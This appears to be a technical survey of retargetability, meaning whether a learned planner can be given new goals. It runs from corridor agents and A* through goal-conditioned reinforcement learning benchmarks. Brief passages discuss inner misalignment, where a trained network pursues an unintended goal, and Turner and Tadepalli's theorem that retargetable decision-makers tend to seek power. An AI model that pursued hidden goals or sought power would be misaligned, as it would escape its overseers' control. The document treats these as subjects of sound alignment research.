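# Retargetability: testing whether a learned planner can be given new goals

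## What it means to give a planner a new goal

A planner is a system that chooses actions based on where they lead several steps later, whatever method it uses internally. It is retargetable to the degree that someone can make it competently pursue a different goal without changing the machinery that finds its plans. Nobody designed the planning machinery in a trained neural network, so researchers have to work out what kind it is, and retargetability looks like a good clue.

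Two simple planners show what retargetability means. The route-finder on a phone accepts any start and end point on its map, and if the user types in a different address, the same program returns a different route. The other planner is an agent (a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, step by step) in a corridor three squares long, with an exit at each end. It can move up or down, and only the bottom exit gives a reward. With practice, it learns to move down from every square, so it always reaches that exit in the fewest possible steps. Within its corridor, it plans as well as the route-finder does. But it has learned only the way to the bottom exit, and if its owner now wants it to leave at the top, it has no input for the new goal.

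### What the corridor agent has learned

Corridors like this are a stock example in reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train an agent by letting it act and scoring the results. Murphy (2024) works through one with numbers in *Reinforcement Learning*. The reward is the score for a single step, here 1 for stepping through the bottom exit and 0 for everything else. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation, usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount is 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 0.9 times the same reward now, and a reward two steps away is worth 0.81 times as much.

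The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from it, and the value function gives every state its value. For an agent that always heads down the corridor, the bottom square has value 1, since the next step collects the reward. The middle square has value 0.9 and the top square 0.81. An agent with these numbers can move to wherever the value is higher without looking ahead, because it did that work during training and stored the results. Work that is done in training so that the system need not repeat it when acting is called amortized. Murphy uses the same word for planning in general, noting that working out a plan at the moment of decision can be slow and that a designer can often put the results into a quick, reactive policy beforehand.

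The drawback is that a value function is specific to one reward. If the payment moves to the top exit, the correct values from top to bottom become 1, 0.9 and 0.81, the reverse of the old list. An agent that still uses the old list moves away from the payment from every square. No single entry represents "the bottom exit", so the owner can't change the goal by overwriting one entry. The owner could retrain the agent with the new reward, but that would replace the planning machinery rather than redirect it.

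A standard way to build an agent that takes a goal is to add the goal g as an input to its policy, written π(a|s,g), and give a reward of 1 only when the agent reaches g. The resulting policy is called goal-conditioned. Input retargeting means changing the goal through an input the system was built to read, such as g or a typed address.

The corridor policy fits in a table with three rows, but in most systems that people worry about, the policy is a neural network. A network's weights are the numbers that training sets. They contain whatever the network has learned and normally stay fixed while it runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, from its weights and current input, so they change whenever the input does. If a network has a goal, the goal might be in either place. It could be spread through the weights, much as the bottom exit is spread through the corridor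 agent's values, or it could be a pattern of activations that the rest of the network uses, much as a route-finder holds an address in working memory. Internal retargeting means changing the goal by editing weights or activations inside the trained network. This is much harder than typing an address, because someone has to find the right numbers first.

### One search, two destinations

Unlike the corridor agent, the route-finder plans when someone asks for a route. It searches, which means it builds or compares possible courses of action before choosing one. The classic search method is A* (pronounced "A-star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) devised in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* to find the lowest-cost path through a graph. A graph is a set of points, or nodes, with connections between some of them, and here each connection has a cost.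 The paper's example is a set of cities connected by roads.

A* keeps a list of places that it has reached but not yet explored. For each such place n it adds up two numbers:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the lowest-cost route to n found so far, and h(n) estimates the cost of getting from n to the goal. The algorithm takes the place with the smallest f. If that place is the goal, it stops and traces the route back from there. If not, it looks up the places one road further on and works out f for each, updating the entry for any place it can now reach by a lower-cost route. It then takes the place with the smallest f again.

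The estimate h is a heuristic, a rule or estimate used to choose which options a search examines first or ignores. For roads, Hart and colleagues suggest the airline distance to the goal. No road can be shorter than the straight line, so this estimate is never too high. They proved that A* returns a shortest route with any estimate that is never too high. An estimate of zero everywhere would also keep the guarantee, but it would not guide the search toward the goal.

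We can try this on a small graph from their paper. It has a start S and three other nodes, here called A, B and C. One-way roads run from S to A (length 3), from S to B (7), from A to B (3) and from A to C (2). We add airline distances of 2 between A and B, 1 between A and C, and 2 between B and C. We then run A* twice from S, once with C as the goal and once with B.

| Step | Goal C: g + h = f | Goal B: g + h = f |
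|---|---|---|
| Explore S, reach A | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Explore S, reach B | 7 + 2 = 9 | 7 + 0 = 7 |
| Explore A, reach C | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Explore A, find a cheaper way to B | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| Route returned | S, A, C (cost 5) | S, A, B (cost 6) |

When the goal is B, A* adds the direct road, of length 7, to its list after the first step. But A has a smaller f, so the algorithm explores A first and finds the detour of length 6. The procedure, the map and every value of g are the same in both runs. Only h differs, because the formula for airline distance takes the goal as an input.

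Suppose someone had removed the blank and, to save time, stored the distances to C in a fixed table, then asked for a route to B. After exploring A, the search would go to C next (5 + 0) and only then to B (6 + 2), arriving one step later than necessary. The table also puts B at a distance of 2 from itself, which is an overestimate, so the proof that the route is shortest no longer applies. This hardly matters with four nodes, but it might matter a great deal on a large map. The program would then plan well for C but poorly for other destinations, even though the search procedure accepts any destination.

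### Two definitions

Alex Flint defined retargetability in 2020 as part of an account of optimization. In this account, an optimizing system is a part of the world that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end states, which Flint calls the target set, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One example is a building site with its crew, materials and blueprint. If someone takes down a wall overnight, the crew rebuilds it the next day. An optimizing system is retargetable if a microscopic change can make it optimize towards a different target set.

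Flint's examples differ in how easily a system can be given a new goal. If a robot's goal is to move a vase to a certain spot, altering a few registers in its memory will make it move the vase to another spot just as reliably. No microscopic change will make a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley settle anywhere else, so one would have to dig a new valley. A tree is somewhere in between. It grows towards its full size and recovers from lost branches, and a grower could in principle redirect it towards leaves of another shape, but only by changing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

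A change that gives a planner a new goal has to be small, and the planner has to still work afterwards. Cutting one wire in the robot is also a small change, and it also stops the vase from reaching the old spot, but it breaks the robot without giving it a new target. Anyone who edits a neural network and sees its behaviour change has to check whether the edit gave the network a new goal or broke it.

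The corridor agent, which moves to wherever the value is higher, raises a less obvious difficulty. If that comparison is reversed, so that the agent moves to wherever the value is lower, it leaves by the top exit from every square. The reversal only makes the agent avoid the bottom exit, but in a corridor with two ends that has the same result as seeking the top one, so the agent seems to meet the letter of Flint's definition. With a third exit down a side passage, the reversed agent would have no way to choose between the two exits that give no reward. So it matters how many goals a system can take, and which ones.

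The other definition, from Wentworth, is stricter here. Readers of Wentworth's proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) turned out to have very different ideas of what "search" meant. Wentworth then defined general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal specification, from a fairly broad class of goals, and returns a plan that achieves the goal or scores well on it. This process has to be inside the system, whereas Flint's question is about the whole system, seen from outside. A thermostat passes Flint's test because a small turn of the dial gives it a new target temperature, but it doesn't meet Wentworth's definition because it produces no plan.

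The definition doesn't specify how the planning process works. The process need not generate complete plans and discard the bad ones. A*, for example, solves the smaller problem of reaching intermediate points on the way to its destination. The process also need not solve every possible problem, which would be computationally infeasible. It does have to handle a broad range of problems, which we can test by measuring how well each plan achieves its goal.

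Wentworth considers retargetability the key feature of such a process. If the goal is an input, changing that input produces a plan for a different goal. The process can also call itself to solve subgoals. For example, to plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to know how to get from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different end point. Task-specific planning, by contrast, is competent planning that works only for the goal, or the few goals, the system was trained on. Whether training tends to produce the general kind is disputed.

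If a trained network contains general-purpose search, someone with good enough tools for reading networks could give that search a new goal. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search, and it has three steps: find the network's internal concept for the chosen goal, find the search process, and set the process's goal input to that concept. This would remove the inner alignment problem, the worry that a network may come out of training with a goal other than the one its makers trained it for. They would still have to pick the right goal, and Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. The method also assumes that the network contains such a search and has a usable concept of the chosen goal. There are some early signs that the tools may come. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) located an encoding of a language model's next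 sub-goal and transplanted it into a task in another programming language, where the model then carried out the same operation in different code.

### Running the definition backwards

General-purpose search is retargetable by definition, but checking whether a trained planner competently pursues a new goal doesn't reliably show whether it contains general-purpose search. The planner might succeed with only task-specific planning, or fail even though it contains general-purpose search.

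An agent can pass a retargeting test without searching. Suppose the corridor agent had a second stored list, for the top exit, and a switch that selects between the lists. It would then go to either exit on request, from any square, but it would still only look up numbers. Real agents can be somewhat like this. *Searching for Goals*, a study of a small agent in a Minecraft-like game, describes the agent as having goal-conditioned reflexes that are at least partly retargetable, but no retargetable long-horizon reasoning.

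A failed test can be hard to interpret. By definition, a planner that cannot take a new goal has no general-purpose search. But a tester observes only that a particular attempt to redirect the planner failed, and the goal may be stored somewhere the tester didn't look. The planner may also search well, but for only one goal. *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) describes a neural system that runs A* on a single fixed problem, building and exploring a search tree step by step. The designers compiled its weights from the valid steps of the search on that problem, so a new destination would mean compiling new weights.

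## Choosing the goals and fixing what must not change

Before testing whether a trained planner can take new goals, the tester has to choose a goal family, which is the set of goals to try. The family should include held-out goals, which the planner never trained to pursue. The tester also has to say which parts of the system count as planning machinery and must stay unchanged, and whether the goal may change through an input, activations or weights. The score needs a floor, which is how often the unmodified system reaches a target anyway, and a ceiling, which is how often the system reaches the target under the best available method of setting it. The tester should also write down beforehand what result would count as a fail.

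The choice of family alone can turn a pass into a fail, as it does for the reversed corridor agent once the family includes a third exit.

### One reshuffle that reverses every preference

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a mathematical definition of retargetability, needed for a theorem about when decision-makers tend to seek power. While Flint's definition covers physical systems, this one covers any function f that takes a parameter θ and gives the probability of ending up in a given set of outcomes. A permutation φ is a fixed way of reordering the entries of θ, such as "swap the first entry with the second", and φ·θ is the reordered parameter.

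Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The function is retargetable from A to B if there is a single permutation φ for which this holds for every θ:

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ)

The same reshuffle must reverse every preference for A over B. The set of allowed parameters must also contain every reshuffled version of its members.

Their example is the arcade game Pac-Man, cut down to three endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Here A contains only the ghost, and B contains the two fruits. For a utility maximizer, θ lists the value of each ending, and Pac-Man always goes to the ending with the highest value. If the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, he goes left and dies. If we swap the ghost's value with the cherry's, he goes for the cherry. The same swap works for every list that ranks the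 ghost highest, because it gives the cherry the highest value. The maximizer is therefore retargetable from ghost to fruit.

| Chooser | How it picks an ending | Retargetable from ghost to fruit? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximizer | Goes to the ending with the highest value | Yes: swap the ghost's value with the cherry's |
| Random picker | Gives each ending a chance of 1/3, whatever θ is | Yes, trivially: it favours fruit two to one already, so there is no preference to reverse |
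| Numerical rule | Takes a number from 1 to 6, and picks the ghost for 1 and fruit for the rest | Yes: swap 1 with any other number |
| Stubborn chooser | Always picks the ghost | No: no θ makes it prefer fruit |

Whether a chooser is retargetable by this definition depends on the direction. The maximizer isn't retargetable from fruit back to ghost, because any one permutation moves only one fruit's value onto the ghost. Swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry turns a preference for the cherry into a preference for the ghost, but if the apple has the highest value, Pac-Man still goes for the apple. In the everyday sense, anyone can send this maximizer to the ghost by giving the ghost the highest value. The stubborn chooser is retargetable from fruit to ghost by the definition, because it has no preference for fruit to reverse.

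The definition depends only on f, not on whether the program that computes f uses search. Turner and Tadepalli point out that an exhaustive tree search can compute what a maximizer would choose. But in a game with three endings, a program could instead store one route to each, compare three numbers, one for each ending, and follow the route to the ending with the largest. Both programs compute the same f.

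*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. It treats how a model behaves on negated sentences and what it represents internally as separate questions, because good behaviour doesn't establish what the model represents.

The definition doesn't require competence either. Suppose Pac-Man's owner wants the cherry and gives it the highest value. The maximizer fetches it, but the random picker does so only a third of the time. The numerical rule can't be told to fetch it, because its number doesn't distinguish one fruit from the other. An appendix to the paper shows that a utility minimizer also meets the definition, and a minimizer would avoid the cherry.

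Turner and Tadepalli have a stronger version that uses n permutations. Each permutation must reverse every preference for A, and no two may lead to the same parameter, so every θ that favours A has n counterparts of its own that favour B. For the maximizer n is 2, because the ghost's value can go to either fruit. For the numerical rule n is 5, and the random picker qualifies trivially for any n. A larger n therefore doesn't indicate a better planner. A working test must also require that the system reach each goal competently and that its planning machinery be the same before and after the change.

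### Retraining is not retargeting

The parameter θ can be an input to the training process rather than to the finished agent. In Turner and Tadepalli's main application, θ is the reward used in training, and they say explicitly that retargetability is then a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy.

Turner and Tadepalli give an example from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items from a series of dangerous rooms. Suppose training with a high reward for keys and a low one for swords produces an agent that stays in the first room, where there is a key. If we swap the two rewards and train again, a good enough algorithm produces an agent that leaves to fetch a sword. DQN, an older algorithm, explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the first room under any such reward, so it isn't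 retargetable in this way. They expect Go-Explore, which explores much better, to be highly retargetable.

Retraining shows that a learning algorithm can produce planners for many goals. But the key-collector and the sword-collector are two different agents, and each may be as unable to take a new goal as the corridor agent is. To find out whether one of them can, a tester has to change something other than its training.

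### Where the machinery begins

This line is harder to draw when someone adds a small trained part to a large frozen system. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They trained the models on positive instructions, then tested them on negated ones, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". One model, π0.5, succeeded on 92.8% of the positive instructions but only 2.6% of the negated ones.

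They then tried several remedies:

| What changed | Success on negated instructions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6% |
| A separate model rewrote each instruction as a positive one | 55.7% |
| Small trained layers inside the frozen model | 88.45% |
| Further training on demonstrations of negated instructions | 88.6% |

The bottom two scores are almost equal, but they support different conclusions. The further training could alter 467 million weights, including those that produce movements, so its score might depend on abilities that the training added. The inserted layers had 11.6 million weights and everything else stayed frozen, so their score shows that the part of π0.5 that produces movements could already pursue the negated goals if it received the instruction in a suitable form.

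Li and colleagues trained the layers for a given set of negated instructions, although they needed no new robot demonstrations. Those instructions are no longer held out for the adapted model, so the result doesn't show that π0.5 could take a goal nobody had prepared it for. A tester who allows weight changes should therefore state which weights may change and what data may be used to choose the new values.

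The fixed machinery may also begin somewhere unexpected. When Li and colleagues stopped the movement-producing part from reading the instruction directly in the deeper layers, the model still acted differently for allowed and excluded objects. When they stopped the image-processing part from reading the instruction, the difference almost vanished. So the instruction affects the movements mainly through the processed image. A tester who treated all image processing as fixed would have excluded the main route by which this model receives its goal.

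Freezing the original weights doesn't fully protect the old goals. In one variant, the inserted layers altered every instruction instead of only the negated ones. Success on negated instructions was still 86.7%, but success on positive ones fell to 40.5%. Retesting the old goals after any change is worthwhile because a system that has gained one goal by losing others has not become more flexible.

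### Four kinds of held-out goal

A held-out goal can be close to or very far from the trained ones. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that trains under varying friction and gravity. In training, either friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.7 and gravity at 1 falls between trained values. Setting both to 0.5 combines values the agent has met only separately, and friction of 0.2 is below the trained range.

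Goals can be sorted in the same way. If a robot has learned to put a mug at various points on a table, a held-out goal might be a point between those or beyond them all. It might combine a familiar object with a familiar action that the robot has never applied to that object. Or it might be a new kind of goal, such as keeping the mug away from a point when every trained goal was to reach one.

Goals between trained ones are usually the easiest to reach and the weakest evidence of retargetability, because a policy can often reach them by blending what it does for nearby trained goals. A high score on trained goals is also a poor guide to what happens outside their range. Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Flow Policy*, trained robot policies on demonstrations and then set goals outside the demonstrated range. A standard goal-conditioned policy succeeded 30% of the time. Their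 own policy, which looks up a demonstration and models how the new case differs from it, succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 97% within the range. Giving the standard policy a more powerful network lowered its success on unseen goals from 30% to 20%, even though all the trained variants scored 94–99% on familiar ones.

New combinations come in two forms. The first pairs a familiar starting point with a familiar goal. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) describes such cases as state-goal pairs that never occurred together in one training trajectory. For example, an agent that has travelled from home to the shop and from the shop to the station might now have to go from home to the station. The second form recombines the parts of an instruction. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen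 and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in a simulated room to find many objects and to lift some of them. When told to lift the others, the agent did so with near-perfect accuracy.

The same agent had much more trouble with "not". Hill and colleagues trained it to find any named object, and to find "not" an object for some of the names, then tested "not" with the remaining names. It was right 40% of the time after training on 6 negated words, 60% after 40 words, and 78% after 100. Hill and colleagues suspect that with few examples the agent learned "not a box" as a name for the other objects in that small training set, and never learned "not" as a separate part. A tester therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether a goal recombines parts the system has learned, even when it seems to, as both "not" with a new name and lifting a new object do.

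Negation is a new kind of instruction for robot models trained only on positive ones. The three such models that Li and colleagues tested succeeded on 1% to 15% of negated instructions. Negation is not fully "held out", however, because the language component of such a model has almost certainly been trained on ordinary text containing the word "except", though not on acting on it.

Kirk and colleagues rank the difficulty roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest: values between trained ones, unseen combinations of trained values, values beyond the trained range, and new values of something with no natural order, such as a new verb. They see no reason to expect a standard policy to handle entirely unseen values correctly, so a failure on such values is weak evidence that a planner is rigid in general.

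Of the 55 test environments in their survey, 20 vary the reward, but none varies only the reward. This is a practical obstacle because when the goal and the surroundings change together, either could cause a failure. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by giving positive and negated instructions in the same scenes, with the same objects and skills.

### Floor, ceiling and fail

The rooms in Hill and colleagues' negation test contained two objects, so an agent that ignored its instructions would be right half the time. A score of 78% is therefore a moderate success, and 40% is below chance. The agent trained on 6 words, which scored 40%, tended to go to the object it should have avoided.

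Random behaviour can be too weak a baseline. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent can beat a random walker by moving well and collecting every object quickly, without following its instructions. They therefore compared the same agent under reliable instructions, which pointed to a rewarded object, and deceptive ones, which pointed to a penalized object. An agent that follows instructions should earn far more under the reliable ones, and they looked for about twice as much. By this test, some of their agents could apply negation to new objects after only six training instructions, provided that the layers processing the image lined up with the squares of the game's grid. Whether an agent learns negation therefore depends on more than the number of examples.

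A ceiling guards against the opposite mistake, which is to read a low score as a failure to follow the new goal. In scenes where the robot had to leave out a particular object, π0, another of Li and colleagues' models, succeeded on about 25% of negated instructions with the inserted layers. It managed only 31% of the positive instructions in those scenes, and 27% of the negated ones after full training on them. The 25% was therefore close to the best that anyone had got from the model, which lacked skill at handling the objects.

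Giving a planner a nearby target sometimes works better than giving it the final goal. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) concerns planners that use a learned model to predict the results of possible actions and score each result by its distance from the goal. The paper proves that this scoring can leave a planner stuck even when every prediction is perfect. For example, if the goal is behind a wall, every short plan that leads round the wall may first lead away from the goal, so staying put scores best. With the model and planner frozen, replacing the final goal with a nearby target from recorded experience let the same systems reach goals they had missed, and helped more than extra search towards the final goal.

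A policy trained for the purpose does not always set the ceiling either. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) used such a policy as a reference for planners that needed no training, and on some tasks a search that started from the demonstrations beat it. A tester should try several methods and use the best result as the ceiling.

With these reference points, the tester can define failure, and should do so before seeing any scores, because almost any middling score can look like partial success afterwards. For π0.5, failure might be a score near 2.6% on negated instructions, in scenes where the model carries out the positive ones more than 90% of the time and some other method brings success on the negated ones close to 90%. Then neither a lack of skill nor an impossible goal would explain the result.

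Whether a system passes depends on the chosen family of goals and on which changes are permitted. The result doesn't show whether the system searches, because systems can pass or fail with or without search. The examples below assume that compiling or training new weights counts as building a new planner.

| | Retargetable | Not retargetable |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches when acting** | A route-finder that runs A* to any address on its map | A neural system whose weights encode A* for one fixed problem |
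| **Does not search when acting** | A corridor agent with a stored list for each of three exits and a switch between them | A corridor agent with one stored list, in a corridor with three exits |

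## Changing the goal through the input

The simplest way to give a planner a new goal is through an input that its designers built for the purpose. The tester doesn't have to access the network's internals, and the weights stay the same for every goal. Some agents with such an input learn in training what to do for many goals, and then react to whichever one they receive. Others learn only how the world responds to their actions, and search for a plan when given a goal.

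### One value function for many goals

The corridor agent would have needed a separate list of values for each exit. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) combines such lists into one function V(s, g), which estimates the return from state s when the goal is g. This function is like a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, where an ordinary value function is a single column.

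To train the function, Schaul and colleagues first found a short list of numbers for each state and another for each goal, so that combining the two lists reproduced the observed values. They then trained a network to produce these lists from s and g. The network needs only a description of a new goal to fill in its column, and Schaul and colleagues showed that this can work for goals absent from training.

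Suppose a corridor has a hundred squares, and the agent trains on goals at every tenth square. If the agent is then given square 25 as its goal, the network can estimate most of the values by blending those for squares 20 and 30. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) attributes the success of value functions that take the goal as an input on new tasks to this kind of interpolation.

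### Learning from goals reached by accident

If the only reward is for reaching g, an untrained agent will almost never get one. Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, addresses this problem. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) explains that when an agent aims for g but ends up at s′, the method processes the attempt again as if s′ had been the goal. For example, if a robot should have put a mug by the sink but left it at the edge of the table, the attempt can serve as a demonstration of how to put a mug at the edge of the table.

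With a fixed set of recordings, nobody even needs to know what the agent was originally trying to do. A common recipe is:

1. Pick a moment in a recording, with state s and action a.
2. Pick a state from later in the same recording and label it g.
3. Adjust the policy to make a more probable when it receives s and g, which means raising log π(a|s,g).
4. At test time, freeze the weights and supply a new g.

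The recipe never pairs a start from one recording with a goal from another, so a recording from home to the shop and another from the shop to the station give the planner no practice at going from home to the station. Researchers call joining the two trips stitching. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) distinguishes exact stitching, in which the trips share a waypoint, from generalized stitching, in which their waypoints don't match.

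### Results on distant goals

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of tests for agents that learn to reach goals from recordings alone. It has 85 datasets of simulated walking, object handling and drawing, and each task has five start and goal pairs for testing. In its "stitch" mazes, each recording is at most four cells long, and the agent may have to join up to eight recordings to complete a test route.

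These are some of the first success rates for the simplest body, a point that slides through the maze:

| Maze | Imitation with relabelled goals | Quasimetric method | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 23% | 80% | 74% |
| Large | 7% | 84% | 13% |
| Giant | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Teleport | 31% | 9% | 34% |

All three methods produce agents that accept any state as a goal, yet in the giant maze two of them never arrive. The hierarchical method uses one level of its policy to choose subgoals and another to reach them. The quasimetric method learns distances d that obey the triangle inequality:

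d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

The distance from home to the station then can't exceed the distance from home to the shop plus the distance from the shop to the station. So what the network learns about short trips limits its errors about long ones.

The teleport maze is as big as the large one but has holes that send the agent to one of several exits at random, including one dead end. The quasimetric method assumes that actions have predictable results, so it tends to rely on lucky jumps. The ranking of the methods also changes with the agent's body. When the agent is a four-legged robot, the hierarchical method succeeds 67% of the time in the large maze and the quasimetric method 18%. A low score on a new goal may therefore come from trouble with walking or randomness rather than from the goal.

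Also, only the pairs of start and goal are held out, so the agent may often have practised reaching the same spot from nearby.

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when practice on nearby goals is enough for distant ones. The property they identify is planning invariance. A policy has it if the policy acts the same way when it receives the final goal g as when it receives a waypoint w that a planner has picked on the way there:

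π(a|s,g) = π(a|s,w)

Suppose such a policy acts optimally for every goal within ten steps of every start, and the planner picks waypoints on shortest routes. For a goal nearly twenty steps away, there is a waypoint about halfway. The policy acts optimally towards the waypoint and acts the same way towards the goal, so it acts optimally towards both. The same argument extends the range from twenty steps to forty, and so on. Myers and colleagues prove that a policy which follows a quasimetric distance can have this property.

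In practice, policies succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. The fraction of its success rate that a policy keeps after a doubling is called η. On a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for a network built to obey the triangle inequality and about 0.5 for networks with a plainer distance measure. If η stays constant, a policy that always reaches nearby goals will succeed 51% of the time at eight times the distance when η is 0.8, but only 12.5% of the time when η is 0.5. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot was trained on goals at most 10 metres away and tested on farther ones. Some methods kept part of their success, but none kept all of it.

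Planning invariance isn't sufficient by itself. A policy that acts at random is perfectly invariant because it ignores the goal, but it rarely reaches it. The proof also assumes that the policy has mastered short trips everywhere, so it doesn't extend to places the agent has never seen.

### Better training, or fewer held-out goals?

Later methods have raised the scores a great deal. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, learn the values of long trips from those of short ones. With a discount of 0.9, a two-step trip has value 0.81 and a three-step trip has value 0.729, so the five-step trip that joins them has value 0.81 × 0.729, or about 0.59. Their method repeatedly splits each recorded trip in half until only single steps remain, then trains on the pieces from shortest to longest. In the giant maze with a humanoid body, the method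 succeeded 93% of the time. Training on the longest pieces first reduced success to 18%.

Across five of the benchmark's hardest tasks, with very large datasets, their method averaged 64%, compared with 55% for the best earlier method. In one of these tasks, a robot arm presses buttons to produce a given pattern of lights, and each press also changes the neighbouring lights. With 24 buttons there are about 16.8 million patterns, and the agent produced the requested one 87% of the time. But when the goal was an arrangement of eight cubes, it succeeded only 5% of the time, and the best of the 14 methods succeeded 15% of the time. As Jeon and Lee note, the cube tasks take fewer steps than the giant maze, so distance alone can't explain the failures.

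Another remedy is to generate the missing pairs. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* describes a model trained on the recordings to predict which states an agent might reach later. It learns partly from states that came later in the same recording, and partly from its own predictions of what could follow one of those states. A prediction that starts at home can therefore pass through the shop and continue along another recording to the station. The policy then trains on a mixture of real and imagined goals. In four point mazes, average success rose from 31% to 79%. With imagined goals from a model that couldn't join recordings, the average was only 37%, so the gain didn't come simply from having more examples.

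The policy does better on pairs of start and goal that the recordings lack because training now includes imagined versions of such pairs. The pairs are therefore no longer fully held out from the policy, which makes them a weaker test of retargetability. The experiment also included three object-handling tasks, in which the plain policy averaged 44% after training on long recordings that mixed many actions, and 13% after training on recordings of one action each. The goal input was the same in both cases. A policy with a goal input can be given a new goal, but which goals it can reach depends heavily on which pairs it has practised.

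### Searching towards whatever target arrives

An agent with a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, needs no practice at particular goals. Once the network is trained, its designers can freeze it and let a search procedure use it to plan for any target. *Aim Short to Reach Far*, a September 2026 study, tested such planners on four simulated tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block into place.

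The agent receives an image of the goal. An encoder E turns the current image and the goal image into lists of numbers, z and q. A predictor F then estimates what z will become after a block u of five actions, and the planner scores the block by the squared distance between the prediction and the target:

J(u) = ‖F(z, u) − q‖²

The planner tries 300 blocks, keeps the best 30, draws new blocks that resemble them, and repeats this for up to 30 rounds. It carries out the best block, observes the result and searches again. The goal appears only in the score, just as the route-finder's goal appears in its airline distance, so replacing q is enough to redirect the planner.

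With images of distant goals, 100 to 150 actions away, the planner usually failed. In another version of the test, the planner aimed at an intermediate target. The method looked through stored recordings for a stretch that began like the current image and ended like the goal, and took as its target the image five actions into that stretch. The model, its weights and the search stayed the same. Two rounds of search towards this nearby target beat thirty rounds towards the final goal on all four tasks:

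| Task | Final goal, 30 rounds | Nearby target, 2 rounds | Nearby target, 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube (move a cube) | 7.0% | 26.6% | 46.9% |
| PushT (push a T-shaped block) | 2.3% | 8.6% | 69.5% |
| Reacher (move a jointed arm) | 25.8% | 64.8% | 75.8% |
| TwoRoom (travel through two rooms) | 1.6% | 19.5% | 46.9% |

As with the goal behind a wall, this can happen even with perfect predictions, as a small example in the study shows. An agent lives on the curve y = x² and can only move right or stay still. It starts at (−1.5, 2.25), on the left side of the valley, and its goal is at (2, 4), on the right. The straight-line distance to the goal is about 3.9 at the start and about 4.5 at the bottom of the valley. Five actions can take the agent no farther than x = −0.875, where the distance is about 4.3. Every possible move worsens the score, so the best block is always to stay still,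 and more search only makes the planner more likely to find that block. If the target is instead a point a little way down the slope, the agent goes there, receives the next point, and eventually climbs to the goal.

A* can recover from a misleading distance estimate because it keeps a list of unexplored alternatives and returns to them. The planner in this study looks five actions ahead and keeps no such list. It accepts the new goal and finds the plan with the best score, but the score is a poor guide to a distant goal. In the terms of Myers and colleagues, the planner is far from planning-invariant.

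The example fits the PushT results well. There, 100 of the 125 failures with the final goal ended with the agent stalled, and all 89 successes with the nearby target involved a detour. On Reacher, however, none of the 95 failures involved a stall, so they must have had another cause.

The recordings also supply a route, which is part of the planning. When the agent replayed the actions from the best-matching recording, without any prediction, it succeeded 83.0% of the time on average. Searching towards the nearby target succeeded 59.8% of the time, although that search had no access to the recorded actions. The improvement therefore shows that the frozen planner can reach many kinds of nearby target, but not that it could have found the whole route unaided. Success also depended on how far ahead the targets were, averaging 69.9% with targets three actions ahead and 9.2% with the final goal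 as the target.

### Goals that no agent could reach

If A* runs out of places to explore on a finite map before finding the goal, the goal is unreachable and the search stops. A goal-conditioned policy gives no such signal, because it returns an action for any g it receives. The search in *Aim Short to Reach Far* also always returns a block, since one block always scores best. Relabelling doesn't help the policy learn to tell reachable goals from unreachable ones, because every relabelled goal is a state that some agent reached.

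The best evidence on impossible targets comes from agents that generate their own targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studies planners that use a generative model to propose target states. Some of these targets are permanently infeasible, and others are temporarily so, for instance because the agent has already used up something it needs. Most of the planners didn't check feasibility and pursued infeasible targets as readily as feasible ones. Adding a network that estimates feasibility, and rejecting the targets it judges infeasible, improved performance in several kinds of planner.

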